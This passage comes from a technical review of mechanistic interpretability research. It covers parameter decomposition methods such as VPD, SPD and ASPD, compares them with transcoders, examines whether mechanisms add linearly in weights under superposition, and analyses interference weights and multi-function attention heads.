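C is unneeded because the input has no component along the direction it reads. B is also unneeded, because its contribution, though large, goes only to a neuron that ReLU sets to zero. An adversarial search therefore can't increase the error by changing the masks of B and C. The largest error it can produce is 0.2, which comes from removing the remainder completely to give $(6, 0)$.

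If the causal importance function had given A a score of only 0.4, the mask for A could be anything from 0.4 to 1. With $r = 0.5$ for both A and the remainder, the first output would be $0.7 \times 6 + 0.1 = 4.3$, an error of 1.9. An adversarial search would set the mask of A to 0.4 and remove the remainder, giving an output of 2.4 and an error of 3.8. Training to reduce either error would raise the score of A again.

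Importance also changes with the input. For $x = (1, -1)$, the contributions of A, B and C are $(3, 0)$, $(0, 4)$ and $(3, 3)$. Both neurons are active and removing any of the three components changes the output, so all three scores should be 1.

### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to their four-layer, 67-million-weight language model, which has six attention heads per layer. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, and decomposed the other 24, which hold about 28 million weights. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents and ended up using 9,972, including 3,709 in the first layer and 848 in the second. On average, 205 subcomponents had a score above zero at each position.

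A subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers in an MLP matrix and 1,536 in an attention matrix, so describing a single position with 205 of them takes at most 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the weights that VPD decomposed. But describing all the subcomponents in use takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, roughly as many as the weights themselves.

To see how well the decomposition preserves the model's abilities, Bushnaq and colleagues compared losses on new text, leaving the remainder out of every decomposed version. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The last column converts each loss into pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

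| Version | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance scores used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of about 6.7% for the correct token, and 3.02 to about 4.9%. The gap looks much larger in the last column because a model's loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later. Even the increase from 2.71 to 2.72 is equivalent to undoing more than a sixth of the training. With only the subcomponents above 0.5, the model performs about as well as the original did after 8% of its training.

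A perfect decomposition would have the same loss in every row. Here, the loss is lower when random masks keep about half of each unneeded subcomponent than when all the unneeded subcomponents are removed, so together they still reduce the loss somewhat.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a published figure for pretraining compute recovered for only one other method, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions. It recovered 10% when it replaced the signals at a single layer of GPT-4. VPD replaces the weights in every layer, but in a far smaller model, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

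### Longer searches for damaging removals

The losses above don't include adversarial masks. Bushnaq and colleagues tested those separately, with searches of increasing length:

| Adjustments in the search | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving all 50,277 tokens in the model's vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 adjustments, the masked model does much worse than that because it assigns high probability to wrong tokens. Yet the search weakened only subcomponents with scores below 1, and most of them had a score of zero.

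The harmless leakage between mechanisms discussed earlier may explain some of this. But the search had to use the same removals for all 128 texts in a batch, and a divergence of 40 is hard to explain by leakage alone. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is achievable, and describe their search procedure as relatively primitive.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP layer, while each unit of a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. The researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the increase in loss. Transcoder units and subcomponents differ in size, which makes it difficult to count active parts fairly, so the researchers used three counts: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP layer, and total active weights. On all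 three, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did at the same count.

This comparison favours VPD, because training had optimised it for the model's final predictions, while the transcoders had learned to imitate the output of each layer. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions too. This required a choice about what each transcoder receives as input. It can receive the signals that the original model would have produced (clean inputs), or the signals that the earlier transcoders produced, including their mistakes (inputs with errors). They tested each per-layer transcoder both ways:

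| Method | Extra loss on inputs with errors | Extra loss on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.18 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD loses its lead over transcoders when their objectives are matched. The best transcoders equal or beat it under the condition they were trained for, but do many times worse under the other condition. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on inputs with errors learn to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying what each layer does. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were less fragile, adding 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced a single layer and 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four.

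VPD's stability is an advantage for understanding how the original model works, though it follows partly from the design. Its parts come from the original weight matrices and run through the original nonlinearities, and its training covers many patterns of partial removal. The comparison omits the model's own neurons, which are the strongest alternative for this report's question.

The subcomponents were also about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder units. In an intruder test, a language model had to find the one text in a group that didn't activate a given subcomponent or transcoder unit. Subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those trained on final predictions, provided the test ignored importance scores below 0.1.

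### The number of subcomponents

A transcoder with more units tends to replace a broad unit, such as one for punctuation, with several narrower ones. This is called feature splitting, and it makes the number of parts depend on the transcoder's size. Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD for feature splitting by giving it half, one, two and four times the usual number of subcomponents. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, whereas the number of transcoder units in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. (The VPD count is lower than 9,972 because it includes only subcomponents active at least once per million tokens.)

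The difference comes from the removal tests, which narrow copies of one subcomponent would fail, just as the lookup table of private components did. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* had reported apparent splitting when the importance penalty was too high. In their VPD post, Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to a mathematical error that let importance scores fall slightly below zero.

The flat count is good evidence that VPD doesn't fill whatever space it has. But it doesn't establish that the model contains about 7,000 mechanisms, because the count may also depend on the strength of the penalties, and the importance penalty is one of the most sensitive settings. A second test is less convincing. The researchers matched parts between small and large versions of each method by the directions they write to. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of units had more than one match in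 the larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. However, subcomponents from different VPD runs often don't closely resemble each other, so a subcomponent may lack multiple matches because it has no match at all.

### Editing the weights by hand

Since a subcomponent has one direction for reading and one for writing, someone who understands it should be able to rewrite it. For the emoticon edit mentioned earlier, Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character, such as the colon in ":)", and tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". They replaced its write direction with the direction that raises the probability of "o":

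$$W' = W - \left(\vec U_c + \alpha\,\frac{\vec u_o}{\lVert \vec u_o \rVert}\right)\vec V_c^\top$$

Here $\vec u_o$ is the direction for "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because $\vec V_c^\top x$ is negative on emoticons, so the two signs cancel.

The edit worked but had side effects. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank change to a weight matrix. With only ten examples, LoRA had a better balance of success and side effects than the hand edit on the text around emoticons, but on general text only the version trained on 947 examples beat the hand edit. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so the experiment shows only that a hand edit can work in a favourable case.

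*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* got more precise results with a later variant, which covers only a chosen set of inputs and leaves everything else in the remainder. During training, the remainder stays fully on for ordinary text but can be removed on the chosen inputs. The study applied this to two lines of Python code that a 12-layer model had memorised, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The researchers then picked two pairs of subcomponents, each with one member for "np" and one for "pd", and swapped the write directions within each pair. As they had predicted, the model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Its predictions on most other text barely changed, even where it would have written "np" or "pd" for other reasons.

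This result is better evidence than the emoticon edit, because the researchers tried only these two pairs and training had never rewarded the subcomponents for giving sensible results when exchanged. The decomposition needed the ordinary text. When it used only the two chosen lines, it reproduced the model's answers, but removing any of the resulting subcomponents damaged unrelated text. More general knowledge will probably be harder to edit than short memorised phrases.

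The targeted approach also takes less compute. In the four-layer model, it used about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition to find 1,638 subcomponents that process CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. Their divergence under adversarial masks was 0.45. A model with only these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but broke down on every other language tested.

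### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

In April 2025, between APD and SPD, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, proposed a different object to decompose. Their method, L3D, takes an input $x$ and the model's output $y_r$ on another, randomly chosen input. It then computes the gradient

$$G = \nabla_\theta\, D\big(f(x \mid \theta),\, y_r\big)$$

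where $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. The gradient is a direction in the space of all weights, and a small step along it changes how far the output on $x$ is from $y_r$. L3D looks for a list of directions such that a few of them can reconstruct the gradient for any pair of inputs:

$$G \approx V^{out}\,\Lambda\,V^{in}\,G$$

$V^{in}$ turns the gradient into one score per direction, $\Lambda$ keeps the largest tenth of the scores in a batch and sets the rest to zero, and $V^{out}$ adds up the corresponding directions. To save memory, each direction consists of low-rank matrices.

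L3D did well on toy networks where functions share weights. In one, ten inputs passed through five hidden neurons, and each output was a different weighted sum of the inputs. L3D found one direction per input with a reconstruction error of 6.4%, and the mixing weights that Chrisman and colleagues read off these directions correlated closely with the true ones ($r^2 = 0.92$). The error rose to 32% for a deeper network that squared its inputs, partly because the researchers allowed fewer directions than inputs.

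Chrisman and colleagues also tried L3D on one attention block of a language model with 8 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. The error was 40%, but many of the 100 directions had a recognisable theme. One mattered most after "Thank", where the next word is "you", and another after phrases like "shook his", where it is "head". They call these results preliminary and mostly qualitative.

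L3D finds weight directions that matter for similar inputs. The main difference from VPD is that these directions don't have to add up to the network's weights, and they have no natural size or sign. Researchers can shift the weights along a direction to see which inputs are affected, but they generally can't remove the corresponding mechanism because nothing specifies how much of it the network contains. L3D also relies on gradients, so it shares one of the faults in APD that SPD was designed to fix.

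### Tying components to activations

VPD learns from the model's final predictions, so in a deep model its training signal has to pass back through many layers. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, proposed activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which learns from the output of the matrix it decomposes. ASPD also uses rank-one pieces, but a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream switches them on and off. Each piece belongs to one feature of the autoencoder and is on only when that feature is active:

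$$\hat y_t = \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(\vec v_c^\top x_t)\,\vec u_c, \qquad g_{t,c} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if feature } c \text{ is active at position } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training simultaneously pushes $\hat y_t$ towards the matrix's true output $W x_t$ and the autoencoder's reconstruction towards the residual stream. The features thus give each piece of the weights a likely meaning.

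Cao and colleagues tested ASPD and VPD on one matrix from each of three language models, with an average of 32 pieces active at a time. The first result below comes from an intruder test in which guessing would score 0.20. For the second, they removed the pieces that most affected one chosen feature. The score measures how much that feature changed relative to others, compared with removing random pieces, so a score of 1 is no better than random.

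| Model | Intruder test, ASPD | Intruder test, VPD | Precision of edits, ASPD | Precision of edits, VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were almost impossible to interpret. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Bushnaq and colleagues, in their post, that parameter decomposition is "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The test may understate what VPD can do, because VPD's settings need a lot of tuning and the researchers who ran the test were promoting a rival method. But VPD still scored near chance on these models when they ignored low importance scores, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend.

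ASPD's pieces don't have to add up to the original matrix, and its training doesn't require that the unneeded ones can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues left these requirements out because adding them had mixed or negative effects on their scores. But those scores measure whether the pieces are readable and whether edits are precise, while the requirements are meant to exclude pieces that reproduce the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. In this respect, ASPD is closer to a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues describe as a special case of their approach. A transcoder of this kind did about as well as ASPD on the intruder test for Qwen-3-8B (0.60) and better on precision for Gemma-2-2B (4.3).

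The test on Qwen-3-8B also covered only one of the model's weight matrices. The largest complete decomposition with ASPD is of GPT-2 small. Cao and colleagues trained 442,368 pieces across 72 of its matrices. The pieces contain about a billion numbers, twelve times as many as the weights they describe. For VPD's full set of 38,912 subcomponents, the ratio is about four.

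## Can mechanisms be added together in the weights?

Unlike ASPD, the methods APD, SPD and VPD require their components to add up to the original weights. They assume weight linearity, which means that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms' weights and that each mechanism's weights are enough to carry it out.

Any list of components adds up to $\theta$ if it includes a remainder, such as the one in VPD or the filler in the lookup table, so the sum alone proves nothing. The assumption is non-trivial only because each component must also have the right strength to perform its function when the unneeded components are removed. If mechanisms share weights in some other way, parameter decomposition may return components that don't correspond to them.

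### Three features in two dimensions

An example that interpretability researchers have debated online shows how the sum can go wrong. A weight matrix multiplies every vector by 5, so $M = 5I$, and the network stores three features in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1/2 \\ \sqrt3/2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_3 = \begin{pmatrix} -1/2 \\ -\sqrt3/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

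It seems natural to give each feature a rank-one component $5\,v_i v_i^\top$, which reads that feature, multiplies it by 5 and writes it back. But the three components add up to too much:

$$5\,(v_1v_1^\top + v_2v_2^\top + v_3v_3^\top) = 5 \times 1.5\,I = 7.5\,I$$

Lowering the strength of each component from 5 to 10/3 corrects the sum, but each component is then too weak to work alone.

| Strength of each component | Output on $v_1$ from its own component | Output on $v_1$ from all three |
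|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5\,v_1$ | $7.5\,v_1$ |
| 10/3 | $3.33\,v_1$ | $5\,v_1$ |

In the second row, a third of the correct output comes from the components for the other two features, whose directions overlap with $v_1$. Removing those components changes the output, so all three count as needed even when only one feature is present. The problem gets worse with more features. If a hundred million features were spread evenly around the same two dimensions, each component would have a strength of one ten-millionth, and a hundred million components would describe a matrix with only four entries.

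Defenders of parameter decomposition reply that this matrix is a single component, and the researcher who raised the example agrees. Because $v_1 + v_2 + v_3 = 0$, any matrix that multiplies $v_1$ and $v_2$ by 5 must also multiply $v_3$ by 5, so no change to the weights can switch off the third multiplication and keep the other two. The network therefore has three features but only one mechanism. This argument resolves the example only because the matrix treats all its inputs alike, and the harder cases involve neurons.

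### Mechanisms that share a threshold

A neuron adds up all its inputs before it applies the nonlinearity, so the effect of one input depends on the others. Suppose three mechanisms, A, B and C, share one ReLU neuron:

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_A + x_B + x_C - 1)$$

Only one of the three inputs is active at a time, and each mechanism's job is to output the amount by which its own input exceeds 1. If we write the three input weights followed by the constant, the weights for each job are

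$$\theta_A = (1,0,0,-1), \quad \theta_B = (0,1,0,-1), \quad \theta_C = (0,0,1,-1)$$

and the weights of the whole neuron are $\theta_{ABC} = (1,1,1,-1)$. The three jobs, however, add up to $(1,1,1,-3)$. When $x_A = 2$, the real neuron outputs 1 and the summed one outputs 0, because it has three copies of the threshold.

This neuron still satisfies a loose form of mechanistic faithfulness. For every combination of the mechanisms, there are weights that run those and leave out the rest, such as $\theta_{AB} = (1,1,0,-1)$ for A and B without C. Weight linearity demands in addition that

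$$\theta_{ABC} = \theta_{AB} + \theta_C = \theta_A + \theta_B + \theta_C$$

Bushnaq and colleagues' formula for mechanistic faithfulness already includes the sum of the mechanisms' weights, which makes faithfulness and additivity easy to confuse. Being able to switch mechanisms off one by one doesn't show that their weights add.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argue that the sharing may often be closer to a pointwise maximum than a sum, though they describe the note as very preliminary. In their example, a network stores two features in one dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative, and has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, whereas adding a weight of 2 for each would give 4. That weight could be treated as a single component, as with the 120-degree matrix, but they think this is less natural when two features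 share only some of their weights. The threshold above fits their description, because the neuron has the −1 that each mechanism needs rather than the total of −3.

Weight linearity can be preserved by making the threshold a separate component, $(0,0,0,-1)$, which is needed whenever A, B or C is. The four components then sum exactly to the neuron's weights, and the unused ones can be removed. But mechanism A now consists of two components, one of which it shares with B and C. If A worked best with a threshold of 1 and B with 1.2, the shared threshold would have to be a compromise that is not ideal for either.

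Adding weights also isn't the same as adding effects. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ could both be 0.8 at once, the neuron would output 0.6, even though either input alone would give zero. An explanation of A would then have to include B.

Bushnaq and colleagues roughly measured how often this happens between VPD's subcomponents. For each pair in the matrix that feeds an MLP layer's neurons, they multiplied how strongly the two write to the same neurons by how often both are important and strongly active at the same position. They scaled the scores so that a subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1. In the first layer, most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the high scores were between subcomponents of the same group, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. The second layer had many more interactions, which they regard as a possible sign that its decomposition is faulty.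 The results are encouraging for weight linearity but far from decisive, because the measure doesn't track whether an interaction affects the model's output.

### Many small circuits in one network

The main theoretical support for weight linearity is a method for building a network in which it holds. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) describes how to pack many small networks into a larger one with too few neurons to give each small network its own. Its error calculation for networks with several layers was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* presents a corrected version.

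The recipe starts with $T$ small circuits, each $d$ neurons wide, and a large network $D$ neurons wide, with at most $z$ circuits active at once. It assigns each circuit neuron to several neurons of the large network, chosen so that two circuits never have more than one in common. The large network's weight matrix, from the second layer on, is

$$W = \sum_t E_t\,w_t\,U_t$$

Here $U_t$ averages circuit $t$'s signals over the neurons assigned to it, $w_t$ is the circuit's own weight matrix, and $E_t$ spreads the result over its neurons in the next layer. The full matrix is a sum with one full-strength term per circuit. Averaging reduces interference between circuits. If each circuit neuron has five copies, a disturbance in one copy shifts the average by only a fifth of the disturbance's size.

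The shared threshold could still cause errors, because one circuit's activity might switch on a neuron that another circuit needs off. *Circuits in Superposition 2* calculates this error separately and finds it negligible. A larger error comes from signals that leak from active circuits into inactive ones, whose weights pass them back as noise in the next layer. The recipe therefore has to assume that inactive circuits do not respond to small disturbances.

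Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of circuits that fit is at most about

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

Capacity for computation thus grows with the number of weights, roughly $D^2$ per layer, whereas the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit prove a related limit in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. For a broad class of problems, any network that computes $m$ features in superposition needs a number of weights at least proportional to $m \log m$. A network therefore can't compute many more things than it has weights, so counting features is a poor way to count mechanisms, as the 120-degree example also showed.

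In practice, the recipe needs a very wide network. *Rotations in Superposition* tested it with hand-written weights for networks that rotate pairs of numbers, and found that the corrected version worked when $T(d/D)^2$ was below 0.004. At that threshold, the large network must be more than 250 times as wide as a circuit before it can hold more circuits than it could by giving each its own neurons. Networks small enough to run on a laptop had little room for superposition.

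A recipe also shows only that additive sharing is possible, not that training produces it. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights, which keep irrelevant inputs away from each neuron, but the toy model it studies has dense circuits. *Computation in Superposition* provides some evidence from training. A network that learned to recognise valid pairs of first and last names partly used the same mechanism as a hand-built version.

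### The toy network with too few neurons

Parameter decomposition seemed to have its own trained example in the toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, an arrangement known as compressed computation. APD and SPD both did well on it. Each function is the ReLU of one input. A network that computed half of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have a loss of 0.083 per feature. The trained network reached about 0.06, so it appeared to be sharing its neurons among all 100 functions.

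Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The network received its inputs along random directions in a larger space, and a residual connection carried them directly to the output. Because the directions weren't exactly at right angles, a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. The neurons therefore had to fit

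$$y = \operatorname{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the correction for the leakage. This extra task gave the network a way to lower its loss without computing more than 50 ReLUs well.

When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the trained network no longer beat the half-and-half solution. For small $M$, the advantage grew almost in proportion to the size of $M$. To test whether the leakage had only helped the network find a good solution, they also trained a network with $M$ present and then continued its training on the clean task. The loss immediately rose to the half-and-half level or above. They haven't fully worked out what the network does, but its success clearly depends on the leakage. The good results of APD and SPD on this network are therefore not evidence that mechanisms add up when they share neurons. The toy network for storing features isn't evidence of this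 either, because each of its weights belongs to just one feature, so the sum holds trivially.

A small change to the training does produce the intended behaviour. *Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) removed the residual connection and replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. For example, suppose one network gets half its outputs wrong by 1 and the rest exactly right, while another gets every output wrong by 0.75. Their average squared errors are 0.50 and 0.56, so the first network has the lower loss. With fourth powers the averages are 0.50 and 0.32, so the second does.

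The new network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Each input activated its own combination of five to seven neurons, and the output matrix identified which combination was active. When the researchers moved one input's activity onto another input's neurons, the output switched to the second input every time. Networks they built from hand-designed combinations and three adjustable numbers had a loss only 12% higher than the trained network's. The researchers plan to run parameter decomposition next and compare its results with this known mechanism. The output matrix will be the informative part of that test, because the input matrix has a separate column for each input and so divides into 100 pieces whether or not the assumption is true.

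### More features than dimensions

In an online dispute about SPD, a critic argued that the method had to treat the output matrix as a single mechanism, as it had in the original toy network. Because the components must sum to the weights, the critic argued, SPD can only return the whole transformation when there are more features than dimensions. The critic expected SPD to struggle with every MLP layer's output matrix in a transformer, since each has a direct linear path to the final predictions.

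The reply was that SPD splits a matrix when later nonlinear steps treat its inputs differently, and that it can find more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. On this view, a toy network's output matrix is often a single mechanism, because separate output weights for each circuit would add a lot of noise for little benefit.

VPD's later results go against the critic's prediction, at least for a small language model. VPD divided the output matrices of the MLP layers into many subcomponents, including the one for emoticons. It is less clear whether these subcomponents have the right strengths. Removing all the subcomponents marked as unneeded made the model's predictions somewhat worse. This could happen if each subcomponent were slightly too weak, as in the second row of the 120-degree table, or if some needed subcomponents had been marked as unneeded.

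### Agreement between runs

If a network has one correct set of mechanisms, repeated runs of the same method should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on their language model with different random seeds and compared the results by mean maximum cosine similarity, which is the average similarity between each vector in one run and its closest match in the other. A score of 1 means that every vector has an exact match.

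| What they compared | Score between runs |
|---|---|
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, subcomponents grouped into larger components | 0.32 |
| VPD before training, read or write directions | 0.13 |
| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
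| Per-layer transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.35 |

The 0.28 for whole subcomponents is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read directions multiplied by that of their write directions. Even if both directions matched at 0.81, the product would be only about 0.65. It is fairer to compare single directions, where VPD scores about 0.5 and transcoders score 0.81. Much of that gap seems to come from the training target, because transcoders trained on final predictions score no better than VPD. A method trained on final predictions can vary whatever the later layers ignore.

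Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be no single correct answer, but a whole space of equally good decompositions. Simple algebra shows how this could happen. If two subcomponents are always needed together, one can replace them with a different pair that has the same sum:

$$u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top = \tfrac12(u_1+u_2)(v_1+v_2)^\top + \tfrac12(u_1-u_2)(v_1-v_2)^\top$$

If the original read directions are orthogonal and equally long, and the write directions are too, each new direction has a similarity of 0.71 to the old ones, and each new rank-one piece has a similarity of 0.5 to the old pieces. Two perfect decompositions could therefore score well below 1 against each other.

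If this explanation is right, grouping the subcomponents that are used together should remove most of the disagreement, because both pairs have the same sum. In the table, grouping raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32, which suggests that most of the disagreement has another source. The evidence is weak, because the grouping method was not carefully tuned.

Runs may differ because the network contains several sets of weights that can do the same job, or because each run stops at a different imperfect answer. The second explanation should be taken seriously because the published decomposition breaks down under a long search for component removals that do damage, so decompositions described as "equally good" may all be flawed. A better test would add up the components each run marks as needed on a given input, then compare the totals from two runs. If the totals agree, the runs have found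 the same working weights and divided them differently. If they don't, the network has redundant weights or at least one run is wrong.

High agreement between runs doesn't prove correctness either, because a transcoder that memorises a common input, as in Olah's absolute-value example, might do so on every run.

### Large weights without a function

Even a correct list of parts doesn't show which parts work together. The obvious way to find out is to multiply one part's output weights by a later part's input weights. The product is called a virtual weight, and superposition distorts it.

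The three directions at 120 degrees show how. Suppose a network writes three features along those directions and later reads them back along the same ones. The virtual weights are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The network only needs the weights on the diagonal. The others are interference weights, which appear because three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. When Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks from different seeds, only the useful weights matched.

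In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic found the same problem in a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million weights. They used a transcoder to split its MLP layer into features, then calculated about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They measured how much a virtual weight helped by removing it and recording the average change in loss.

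Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, but this combination never occurs in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Other large weights were useful, such as the largest ones from a feature for Chinese text to the pieces of Chinese characters. Size alone therefore can't show which connections matter, and this is a further problem for methods that cluster neurons by weight size.

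Turner and colleagues had more success with a measure of how much each virtual weight changes the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and the weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful. But in a random sample, 48% of the virtual weights lowered the loss on average, and the share was still in the tens of percent when the researchers counted only statistically clear effects. That leaves tens of millions of helpful connections, many times the number of weights in the original model, so the result still isn't simple. The researchers suspect that a better choice of parts would need fewer connections.

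Virtual weights are not parts of $\theta$, and Turner and colleagues point out that generally no change to the original weights removes just one virtual weight. In the matrix above, for example, no change to the two-dimensional directions can set one −0.5 to zero and leave every other entry as it is. Parameter components avoid this problem because one can remove them from the real network. But the connections between them also pass through the residual stream, and Turner and colleagues expect similar interference there.

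## Attention functions shared between heads

An attention head may perform several functions, or it may share one function with other heads. Both can happen in the same layer, but detecting each requires a different experiment.

### A head with three jobs

A study of a single task shows only what a head does on that task. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, across ordinary text. Their tool shows which tokens a head connects. It also splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position (the query) and one at the position it attends to (the key).

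Earlier work had studied one early-layer head for its part in tracking the length of the current line of text. On ordinary text, this head connects three kinds of token pair:

| Text | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| A year such as 1776, which the model reads as two tokens | "776" | "1" |
| A long word such as "interpretability" | "ability" | "interpret" |
| Line breaks | A newline | An earlier newline |

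The first two could be one function, since both link a later piece of something to its first piece. To see whether the head processes them the same way, Luger and colleagues collected its queries, keys and outputs on the token pairs where it had the largest effect, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The three kinds of pair formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs.

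The head therefore probably does three separate jobs, but Luger and colleagues use such clusters to generate hypotheses, not to test them, because the directions that vary most may not be the ones that affect attention. A better test would be to find weights for three new heads that each do one job and together reproduce the original head's output. Nobody had done this for a real head when they wrote. The description of each job is also incomplete. When they tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit none of the examples had shown.

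A head can have several jobs without any superposition, because it can write to the residual stream in many directions and use a different one for each job. A neuron adds only a single direction, so if it has three meanings, later layers need other neurons to determine which applies. A head with three jobs could therefore contain three modules that share little except a softmax. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this is true of the head they studied, or whether other heads contribute to the same jobs.

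### Heads that only look varied

Listing the contexts in which a head is active isn't enough to identify its functions. Another head in Haiku 3.5, from a middle layer, helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option. But the examples that activated it most included no multiple-choice questions, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud.

In the examples Luger and colleagues examined, the head's OV circuit always copied content from the token it attended to. Its QK circuit linked a position where the model was about to produce a type of content to content of that type that the model had marked as relevant. The features involved were completely different for a multiple-choice question, a sentiment label and a dialogue between two speakers, so the head might have had one function or many similar ones.

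Luger and colleagues passed the feature for "correct answer" through the multiple-choice head's key weights and looked for features that ended up close to it. The closest ones marked other kinds of relevant content and were almost at right angles to it in the residual stream, so the key weights had made different features similar. When they did the same with a feature for years in the line-length head, they found only other features for years. Their best guess is that the multiple-choice head has one general function, but they aren't sure, because they checked only a handful of examples and can't yet state the function precisely enough to test it on the rest.

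Some heads are good candidates for modules. One attends from "gleam" to the line break that followed the rhyming word "dream" and copies it. This is ordinary induction, except that the QK circuit matches a vowel sound rather than a particular token. Similar heads match words with their translations or opposites.

The evidence for another middle-layer head is mixed. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. But many of its examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit this rule, and some don't involve places at all. The controlled sentences show that the head has this mechanism, but they don't rule out others.

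### Singular directions inside a head

If a head has several functions, they may use different directions within its weight matrices. Singular value decomposition is a standard way to split a matrix into directions:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\,\vec u_k \vec v_k^\top$$

Each term reads from one direction, $\vec v_k$, and writes to another, $\vec u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. The read directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the write directions.

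*Beyond Components* applied this to GPT-2 small, training a mask to keep as few directions as possible for a given task. When the task was to choose the right name in sentences about John and Mary, the masked model kept about 9% of the directions and matched the full model's answer 77% of the time. When the task required an answer larger than a number in the prompt, it kept about 5% but matched only 33% of the time.

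In one of the heads that copy the right name, the seventh direction had an average value of +3.5 on names and −4.4 on action words such as "went". The 28th had high values on names, especially at their first mention (5.2 for the first "Kevin" in one sentence and 2.1 for the second). The first direction had a value more than 20 times larger on the opening token of a text than on any other token. It looks like a separate function, but the other two both respond to names and may be parts of one function. These values show only what the directions respond to, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't worked out what each one causes.

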